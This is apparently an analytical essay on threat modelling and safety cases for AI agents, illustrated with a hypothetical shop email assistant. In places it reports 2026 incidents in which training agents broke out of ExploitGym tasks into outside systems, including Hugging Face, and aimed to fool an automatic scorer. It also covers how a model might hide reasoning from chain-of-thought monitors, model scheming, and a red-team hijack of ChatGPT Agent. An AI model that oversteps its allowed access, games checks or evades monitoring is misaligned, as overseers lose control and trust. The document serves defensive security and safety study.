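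After the July incident, OpenAI built a propensity test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could reduce this rate more than a hundredfold. These experiments don't show how a model would behave under another company's instructions.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A review like this can find gaps in an argument about misaligned behaviour, but it cannot check the underlying tests.

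### Whether to model the agent as an adversary or a hazard

A company worried about insiders asks what harm a malicious employee with legitimate access could do by finding gaps in the controls and hiding their tracks. Some people would analyse a capable AI agent in the same way. Safety engineers usually analyse a dangerous machine without attributing intent to it. For a boiler, they look for the conditions under which it explodes, such as a blocked valve, and design the system so that those conditions cannot arise or cannot cause injury.

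Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain why safety and security call for different methods. Safety work has mostly aimed to prevent a system from harming the world around it, often by accident. Accidents tend to follow fairly stable patterns, so past data can give useful probabilities. Security work has mostly aimed to protect a system from malicious outsiders, who change their methods and look for the weakest point, so security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case.

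Qi and colleagues want risk management to include both safety and security perspectives. They point out that a measure can work well against accidents but badly against attackers, so a team should evaluate it separately for each. They list uncontrolled "rogue" AI as a safety concern, but note that safety researchers increasingly consider adversaries too.

The 2026 incidents do not fit neatly into either the adversary view or the hazard view. OpenAI's technical report leans towards treating models as adversaries. It advises organisations to assume that models may find new vulnerabilities and attack the security controls, and to use several independent controls for each security objective. Anthropic leans towards the hazard view in the account of its own incidents. It found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and concentrated on configuration and monitoring. In Fortune (2026),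 a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The best argument for worst-case planning does not require an agent to have malicious intent. It only requires the agent to keep searching. Suppose the isolation of a test environment has a flaw that one agent in 10,000 would find. ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, and with 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is:

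> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If agents can also share what they find, all of them can use what any one of them discovers. The usual probability estimate for an accident would not account for this, because it assumes that failures are independent.

The hazard approach has an advantage of its own, which is that it led to causes an insider analysis would probably have ignored. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

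> (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents also tended to spend longer on difficult tasks, which gave them more time to explore, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility. It still suggests that removing broken tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck would be an easy control. That would do little to stop a spy, who has a reason to break in whether or not the assigned work is possible.

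The choice also determines how far a team can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. Such monitoring would have worked in July because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint investigation, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. An adversary who expected people to read its reasoning might leave out the incriminating parts. A team can therefore count the monitor as a control against agents like those in July, but should not assume that it would catch one trying to hide what it was doing.

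It seems best to use worst-case planning for what an agent could reach and hazard analysis for what might lead it there. This goes slightly further than Qi and colleagues, because it plans for the worst case, as one would with an attacker, even though the system may have no hostile intent. The effort should depend on how capable and persistent the agent is. The shop's assistant handles one email at a time with two tools, so the database restriction already covers most of what it could reach. The hazard analysis suggests an easy addition, which is to let the assistant pass an email to an employee, without the shop counting this as a failure, when a customer asks for something it cannot do, such as changing the address on a parcel that has already left.

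## How many threats the method finds and how many it misses

Every control and test in the online shop's record addresses a threat someone on the team thought of. Researchers have tried to measure how many threats people find with these methods, how many they miss and how long the work takes. Most of the evidence is about STRIDE applied to conventional systems, and much of it comes from studies of students.

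### Precision, recall and threats per hour

Precision is the share of the threats on a team's list that are correct. Recall is the share of all existing threats that the team found:

> precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)
>
> recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

One student team studied by Scandariato and colleagues listed 21 threats, of which 18 were correct, and overlooked 44. Its precision was 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86, but its recall was 18 ÷ 62, or 0.29. Someone reading only the team's list could check its precision but not its recall. For a security team, low recall is usually worse than low precision, because an incorrect threat wastes a few minutes of discussion, while an overlooked one gets no control and no test.

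Productivity is the number of correct threats found per hour. Some researchers count person-hours and others count elapsed hours, so four people who find eight correct threats in two hours score one by the first count and four by the second.

Recall is the hardest to measure because it requires a complete list of threats, which nobody has for a real system. Researchers use a substitute, often an expert's own threat model, which they call the ground truth and treat as complete. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts disagree, work at different levels of detail and miss threats too. The level of detail alone can change the result, because "An email extracts another customer's address" could count as one threat, or as five if the expert lists each route separately.

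### What 57 students found

Scandariato and colleagues took their ground truth from Microsoft's threat trees. Two experts decided which leaves of the trees applied to the newspaper system, and for most teams about 60 did. An entry counted as correct if it matched one of these leaves, fitted the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. Teams needed to give only one example of each kind of threat.

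| | First two years | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 41, in ten teams | 16, in four teams |
| Security controls in the system | None | Authentication and authorisation |
| Correct threats per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The 1.8 leaves out the time that teams spent writing up their threats. With it, the rate was 0.9.

Recall varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60. Seven of the ten teams in the core study found less than 30% of the threats. The team that found 53 had the smallest diagram and listed the most incorrect threats. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

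The students rated STRIDE's diagram and table of categories as easy, and finding and documenting threats as of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues suspected that the students had little idea how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more, although ten teams are too few to be sure. If the students did misjudge their work, other teams may also struggle to judge whether they have done a good enough job.

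Teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than threats in any other category, missing almost three times as many as they found. But in the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept missing. This suggests that combining lists from separate teams would help. If each of two teams had an independent 36% chance of finding any given threat, together they would find about 59% of the threats (1 − 0.64²).

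The study used Microsoft's threat trees as ground truth, so a real threat that matched no leaf would have counted as an error. The figures therefore measure how well students applied Microsoft's catalogue. Because the trees had no branch for prompt injection, the recall of 0.36 is not an estimate for a team analysing an AI agent, though there is no obvious reason to expect such a team to do better.

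### Experienced teams and high-priority threats

Professionals might do better than students, and they might not want a complete list of threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of STRIDE at an automotive company, on an app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, ranking threats after finding them. A team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, which starts with risk. Its users mark the important assets on the diagram and the security property that matters most for each, then look only for threats to those properties.

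| Correct threats | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It spent its first session on the diagram, so it did not find them sooner. It left out six medium- and low-priority threats that the STRIDE team reported, skipping three because of eSTRIDE's rules and judging the other three infeasible.

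The eSTRIDE team's twofold lead in high-priority threats somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The team had an extra member, a trainee, and worked for about five hours while the STRIDE team worked for four, so it spent 20 person-hours against 12. Per person-hour, the difference is much smaller, with the eSTRIDE team finding 0.40 high-priority threats and the STRIDE team 0.33. Tuma and colleagues also warn that some differences in how the teams worked may be due to the people involved.

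The result held up in a second company case. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports on both cases together. The total number of threats found was again equal, but eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall in the 2019 study, but the overlap between the two lists allows a rough estimate. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Of the eSTRIDE team's 13 correct threats, the STRIDE team had also found six. If the STRIDE team found the same share of all threats, the total would be:

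> 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26

The teams found 19 different threats between them, so about seven would still be missing. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. Both teams probably noticed the most obvious threats, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The threats that eSTRIDE skips on purpose have the opposite effect. The shop could still try this with little effort by having two people go through the STRIDE questions separately before they compare notes. A small overlap would suggest that both had missed a lot.

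### How marking changes precision

Tuma and colleagues report a precision of 1 for both industrial teams because neither team listed an incorrect threat. But the researchers set aside 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats as too vague to judge. One read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team never discussed how somebody would hack the phone. If the vague threats counted as errors, the team's precision would be 12 ÷ 27, or 0.44.

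*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* used a rule close to this stricter one. The researchers marked a threat as incorrect if its description or assumptions were missing. The participants were 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, who spent about two hours analysing a home-monitoring system. The original experiment had 110 students in teams of three to five.

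| | Precision | Correct threats per hour, per team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, per element | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Original, per interaction | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| Replication, per element | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Replication, per interaction | 0.43 | 3.57 |

STRIDE per element did slightly better in the original experiment and slightly worse in the replication, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The replication's results also varied too much to show that the variants perform equally well. One pair, for example, listed 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. A team choosing between the variants therefore has little reason to expect one to be more precise or faster than the other. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication did not measure.

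Published precision for STRIDE ranges from 0.40 to 1. The variation depends partly on who applied the method and how much time they had, and partly on how researchers treat entries like "the phone can be hacked".

### Three AI-aware methods on one company's system

The best comparison so far for systems that contain language models is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, by Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026). They searched the literature in June 2025 and found 337 papers, of which they kept 137 after screening titles and abstracts and eight after reading the full texts. To meet the final requirements, a method had to focus on generative AI and have been validated in a case study. Only two did, so the researchers relaxed the validation requirement to add a third.

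The three methods were:

- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models
- ADMIn, which lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs
- ThreatFinderAI, the tool that matches a labelled diagram against catalogues

The researchers applied all three to a small or medium-sized company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The system's diagram has 46 elements, and the researchers analysed the parts that use a language model. They checked the results against OWASP's ten leading risks for language-model applications. One of the ten, weaknesses in the stored representations that a search step uses, did not apply.

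| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Methods that covered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private data | All three |
| Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model | All three |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests exhaust the computing capacity or budget | All three |
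| Supply chain | A model or library from outside brings in a weakness | None |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | None |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than it should | None |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its standing instructions | None |
| Misinformation | Somebody relies on a wrong answer | None |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine categories. Using all three methods together would still cover only four, because they share gaps. The gap in excessive agency is especially serious for agents. A shop that relied on these methods might not list a refund tool without limits as a threat. The supply-chain gap matters to any company that rents its model.

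Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call the study exploratory. It covers one system, and the researchers had to decide which threats belonged to which OWASP category. A method could get credit for a category after finding only one of its threats, so a score of four out of nine does not mean the method found 44% of the threats. The researchers did not run ordinary STRIDE for comparison, so the study cannot show that AI-aware methods do better than an analyst who uses STRIDE and then reads the OWASP list.

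Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest of the methods on every question. They had read a report of the results but hadn't applied any method themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. Their comments are more useful. One wrote, about data leaking through outside services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They also wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task tracker.

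### Automation and its ground truth

Language models could make threat modelling much faster, and they are not subject to fatigue when working through a long table. It is harder to establish whether they find the right threats, because each evaluation uses a different ground truth.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that starts from a picture of an agent's architecture. Three models that can read images each suggest threats, using the STRIDE categories and the extra one for attacks on AI agents. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss then merges their suggestions into one threat model. The developers trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated records and set aside a sixth of them for testing.

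Bandara and colleagues claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they report no precision or recall. Their evidence is training curves and examples. In one example, which covers a single diagram, a model identified only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also found corrupted context and unsafe use of tools. The curves also show signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its training examples. A good score on the test records would not have proved the claim, because it would mainly measure agreement with the software that generated them.

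*Auspex* (2025) evaluated another language-model assistant for threat modelling by asking experts to rate the generated threat models and say whether each threat was a false positive. The experts mostly agreed that the threats were realistic. Such ratings can reveal incorrect threats, but an expert reviewing a finished list may not notice missing threats.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two language models agreed, because nobody has published an expert-checked set of privacy threats to AI systems to compare their answers against. The models agreed on about 78% of possible threats to a face-recognition system and 72% for a self-driving car. This shows that the output is fairly stable, but it is weak evidence that the output is correct, because both models received the same background material and could easily miss any threats it left out.

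A more demanding test uses applications deliberately filled with security flaws. Adamov and colleagues gave diagrams and descriptions of two such applications to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. An expert checked how many of the 70 known flaws the threats each tool listed covered. ThreMoLIA covered 65 and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

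This result is encouraging, and flaws that really exist are a much firmer ground truth than an expert's opinion. But the people who ran the test had built the winning tool. They did not count false positives, on the reasonable grounds that a threat can be valid even if nobody planted a matching flaw. Without a penalty for length, however, a tool could score well by listing as many threats as possible. GPT-5 may also have been trained on the applications, and although the researchers renamed them, that might not have been enough to disguise them.

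The 65 also depends on combining two runs for the larger application, a banking site with 63 flaws. The runs covered 54 and 52 flaws separately and 58 together, so they must have had 48 in common. These numbers provide a check on the fish-counting method:

> 54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5

The estimate suggests that the two runs had found almost everything, but they had missed five known flaws. Two runs of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so a person and a model would probably make a better pair.

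Researchers who tested models they had not built reported less favourable results. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight language models descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. They tried 52 combinations of models and settings. Models with extra training in security or telecommunications did not consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but still not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Some answers contained invented categories or explanations that contradicted the chosen label.

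Pourhanifeh and colleagues compared the models' answers with another research team's published classification of the six threats. This tests whether a model can label a known threat, which is easier to mark than whether it can discover one, but less useful. It also treats one set of labels as correct, although published methods classify attacks such as evasion differently. The study used relatively small open models, so its results may not apply to the strongest ones available in 2026.

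These tests support using a language model to add to a human team's list of threats, but not to replace the team. The best coverage figure comes from a test that a tool's own developers ran on two applications.

### Whether threat modelling prevents harm

Finding threats is useful only if it leads to a safer system. No controlled study appears to have shown that threat modelling leads to fewer vulnerabilities or incidents later. Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft had often credited STRIDE with improving its products but had never published figures on the method's effectiveness.

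A case study by Stevens and colleagues (2018) comes closer than most to measuring the effects of threat modelling. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reports that the study examined the impact of introducing threat modelling at an organisation new to it, and that the 25 practitioners who took part produced very accurate results. Because the study covered only one organisation, it cannot show what would have happened there without threat modelling. Developers interviewed in other research saw value in STRIDE despite the effort, but their opinions do not measure its effects.

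Some evidence suggests that using STRIDE changes the security requirements people write. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams write requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication, even though the assignment mentioned it, and assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of login details and sessions that expire. They also began to plan for controls failing, for example by adding logs in case somebody got around the access rules. But the teams had spent many more hours on the system by then, and a second attempt might have been better than the first even without STRIDE.

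A proper test would be expensive because serious incidents are fairly rare. Suppose 10% of comparable systems have a serious incident each year and threat modelling halves that to 5%. Researchers would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to assign the method at random, since companies that choose threat modelling probably take other precautions. Counting reported vulnerabilities instead would provide more data, but a team that looks harder for flaws may report more of them, which would make a useful method look harmful.

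## From a threat model to evidence others can check

Suppose a kettle manufacturer is considering letting the online shop's assistant answer its warranty emails. The shop's team, which wants the contract, sends the threat model it wrote, with the diagram, the ranked threats, the controls and the residual risks. The manufacturer's security engineer can follow the reasoning, but she can't tell whether anyone built the database restriction, whether the tests ran on the version now in use, or which threats the team left out.

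To give her a reason to rely on the assistant, the shop has to connect each claim to evidence she can inspect or reproduce, and admit its unresolved doubts. An assurance case is a structured argument that does this. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces have since adopted it.

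### A small assurance case for the shop

The shop starts with a claim that names an attacker, a version and the outcomes it rules out:

> An outsider who can only send email cannot make release 12 of the assistant disclose another customer's record or pay out money.

Under this top claim, it writes one sub-claim for each serious threat on its ranked list:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
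| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The database refuses any request for a record that is not the verified sender's | The access rule, and a log of 500 direct requests for other customers' records, all refused | The live database uses the same rule as the tested copy | An engineer may loosen the rule during an outage |
| The mail system stops messages with forged sender addresses | Results of forged messages sent from outside the company | Customers control their own mailboxes | A thief with a customer's email password passes every check |
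| A note saved from one customer's email never enters another customer's prompt | The code that fetches notes, and a search of a month's prompts for phrases planted in test notes | Employees do not copy notes between customers | The search would miss a note that the assistant had reworded |
| The assistant cannot make a payment | A payment request with the assistant's credentials, which the payment service refused | No other tool can reach the payment service | Somebody may connect a refund tool without updating the case |

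The manufacturer's engineer can repeat the payment test in a few minutes. She can read the access rule and send her own forged messages. If she finds a problem, the table shows which claim it affects.

Assurance specialists call a doubt that could defeat a claim a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater, including where it came from and which parts of the argument it affects. One doubt can affect several parts. For example, the thief with a customer's email password defeats the sub-claim about sender addresses, and he also gets the customer's records because the database trusts the identity that the mail system passes on. Recording a doubt's source lets a reader distinguish one based on a real incident from one that somebody thought of in a meeting.

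The manufacturer should probably worry more about a safety case with no open doubts than about one that lists some. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists doubts about an example safety case for AI agents under oversight. One doubt, that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, is marked "acknowledged, unresolved". The paper warns readers not to take open doubts as evidence that the case will fail.

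### How one missed threat defeats the claim

The top claim could be false even if all four sub-claims in the table are true. For every incoming message, the shop's code adds any earlier correspondence to the prompt. Suppose it finds that correspondence by looking up the order number in the subject line.

A stranger writes from his own address, puts Ana's order number in the subject, and asks the assistant to confirm the delivery address "I gave you last time". The mail system correctly verifies him as the sender. The code fetches Ana's old emails from the mail archive, and the assistant repeats the address it finds in them. It never queries the database for Ana's record, so no request is refused and no alarm goes off. The release tests missed this because their test customer had placed an order but had never written to the shop.

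The evidence in the table is still genuine. The gap is in the step from the sub-claims to the top claim, which needs another premise:

> no listed route works + there is no unlisted route → the top claim is true

Nothing in the table supports the second premise. Suppose the engineer is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims, treats them as independent, and is 70% confident that the list is complete. Her confidence that the argument holds is:

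> 0.95⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 57%

If the shop ran many more tests and raised her confidence in each sub-claim to 99%, the total would reach only about 67%. Raising her confidence in the list to 90% instead would bring the total to about 73%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the shop should spend some of its testing budget looking for new routes, given how many threats teams usually miss.

The shop can also make the argument depend less on its list. Its code could tag every piece of customer data with the customer it belongs to, and refuse to assemble a prompt that contains anyone's data but the sender's. This check covers any route that brings another customer's tagged data into the prompt, so it would have stopped the leak of Ana's address even though nobody had thought of the mail archive. The tags then become the weak point, since data with the wrong tag would get through.

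Large developers miss failures in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

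### Safety cases at the companies that train models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think those models are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models, such as the shop.

OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases for training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

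The guidelines ask for specific evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training data for tasks that reward cheating and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They should also have models from the training run attack the isolated environments that contain the run, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use of a model or its public release.

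Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

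*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. On 30 November the company proposed limits for the whole industry, as News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

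None of this would answer the kettle manufacturer's question. A good safety case for training the model that the shop rents could reduce the chance that the model behaves strangely, but it could not show that the shop looks up the right customer's old emails.

### The tendency to look for supporting evidence

Somebody who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons to think so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how this can weaken even a careful argument. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has this form:

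A scheming model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. This model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means the ability to hide actions from oversight, and situational awareness means a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind's experiments tested the second premise, but the reviewers found a serious problem with the first.

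Two software failures caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both companies had ordinary controls, and in each case a single accepted change got past them.

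These accidents show that someone with the right access could do great harm through one change that looked routine, though they do not show that a scheming model would succeed. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence than the reviewers suggest, because its loss was below the $1 billion they set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

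DeepMind supported the first premise partly by claiming that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees in the paper, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They also could not tell which tools the model would have, which parts of Google would use it, or whether the safety case had influenced any decision to deploy it.

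The reviewers found DeepMind's argument unusually explicit and praised the company for publishing the evaluations. If it had released only the test results, nobody outside the company could have seen that the conclusion depended on an untested premise.

### Replies to the critics of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has objected that safety cases harm the way developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's life. They accept much of the criticism of current practice at AI companies. AI developers too often argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development,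 and tests are one part of the argument for its safety.

The reply works if the team starts the safety case early enough for the evidence to change the design. It works less well if a manager asks for the case a few days before release, since by then almost everyone involved wants to conclude that the system is safe to release.

One remedy is to assign somebody to argue the other side. OpenAI's guidelines include "dissents", in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. DeepMind's outside reviewers wrote counter-arguments and developed the three most promising. A more formal version, the risk case, sets out why a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases. They note that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are reasons to doubt risk cases as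 official documents, but they are weak reasons against paying two people to attack the argument before a release, which the shop could do for the price of a few days' work.

The AI commentator thezvi raises another objection in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries about relying on a list of risks, and he doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A model much more capable than its developers could find a route that nobody had listed, as the stranger did with Ana's order number.

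Feakins and colleagues' example has this weakness. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but the argument examines only two hazards: deception by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example is only an illustration, and a real case would cover more, but it shows how easily a top claim can become broader than the hazards examined. A developer that has studied two hazards should claim to have controlled only those two.

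### What different readers can inspect

An argument is only as useful to a reader as the parts they can check. For the shop, access might look like this:

| Reader | What they can inspect | What they have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | The replies, the privacy notice and any published summary | Almost everything behind them |
| Business customer | Whatever the contract provides, such as the assurance case, test reports and the right to run tests | Code and logs that the shop keeps back |
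| Auditor | Code, settings and logs within the agreed scope | Anything outside the scope |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, often after a complaint | Anything it lacks the staff to examine |

The shop rents its model, so it knows little about the training data and can pass on little evidence about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes responsibility for agents as spread across model developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. None of these can assure the whole system alone. The kettle manufacturer may therefore need evidence from the model's developer as well as from the shop.

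Testers with good access can find threats that the owner would have dismissed. In July 2025, testers from the US government's CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that they found two conventional security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. This worked about half the time and let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that scored the two flaws separately could well have ranked both near the bottom.

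OpenAI had given these testers early access, which helped them understand how the system was built.

### The terms of an outside assessment

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms, which differ a great deal:

| Assessor | Task | Important limit |
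| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI attests to it or they confirm it independently |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
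| Goodfire | Analyses what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside assessors "employee-level" access in September. Critics consider these terms much weaker. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. The magazine has a stake because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits it describes come from the published terms. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

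OpenAI replies, in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the access gives assessors enough evidence "to pursue independent evaluations and uncover failures we may not have anticipated." The terms partly support this. METR sets its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions, so a reader could at least see where evidence is missing.

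The most serious gap is that, according to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A safety case relies on those practices. If it assumes that an engineer answers every serious alert within 30 minutes, somebody outside the company should check the record of alerts and response times. Likewise, the kettle manufacturer should check the shop's logs and choose for itself which week to examine, because the shop could otherwise offer a quiet one.

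### Publishing the threat model

SecureDrop is an open-source system through which whistleblowers send documents to journalists anonymously. Its developers publish an extensive threat analysis, along with the assumptions the system's protection depends on, and invite outsiders to examine both. A whistleblower may risk prison by using the system and cannot audit it alone. Because the analysis is public, independent experts can do some of the auditing, and whistleblowers can learn which mistakes the software cannot protect them from.

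Publishing a threat model also informs attackers, and how much this helps them depends on the control. If the shop publishes that its database returns only the verified sender's records, an attacker learns that requesting other people's records directly will fail. But if it publishes that it holds a sender's mail after three flagged emails, an attacker can send two from each address, so 50 addresses allow 100 attempts without triggering the rule.

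SecureDrop also reveals less by publishing its threat model than the shop would, because its code is already public. The shop's code is private, so a detailed diagram would save an attacker some work. But an attacker can learn a lot anyway by writing to the assistant and studying its replies, and keeping the diagram secret hides it from honest people who might have noticed the problem with the mail archive.

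The shop can sensibly publish its claims, its assumptions, the harms it has accepted and the controls that work even when an attacker knows about them. It can show filter settings, alarm thresholds and unrepaired flaws only to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. If the shop leaves something that affects a claim out of the published version, it should say so there, as Apollo may do in its reports.

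### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

A company may produce this evidence because the law requires it or because it chooses to. The difference matters to outsiders because a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. A company that follows the code has to model threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, and update the threat model when the system changes. Developers have to tell the organisations that run their systems about any threat they could not resolve, and those organisations have to tell users. This comes close to requiring a published list of residual risks. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory.

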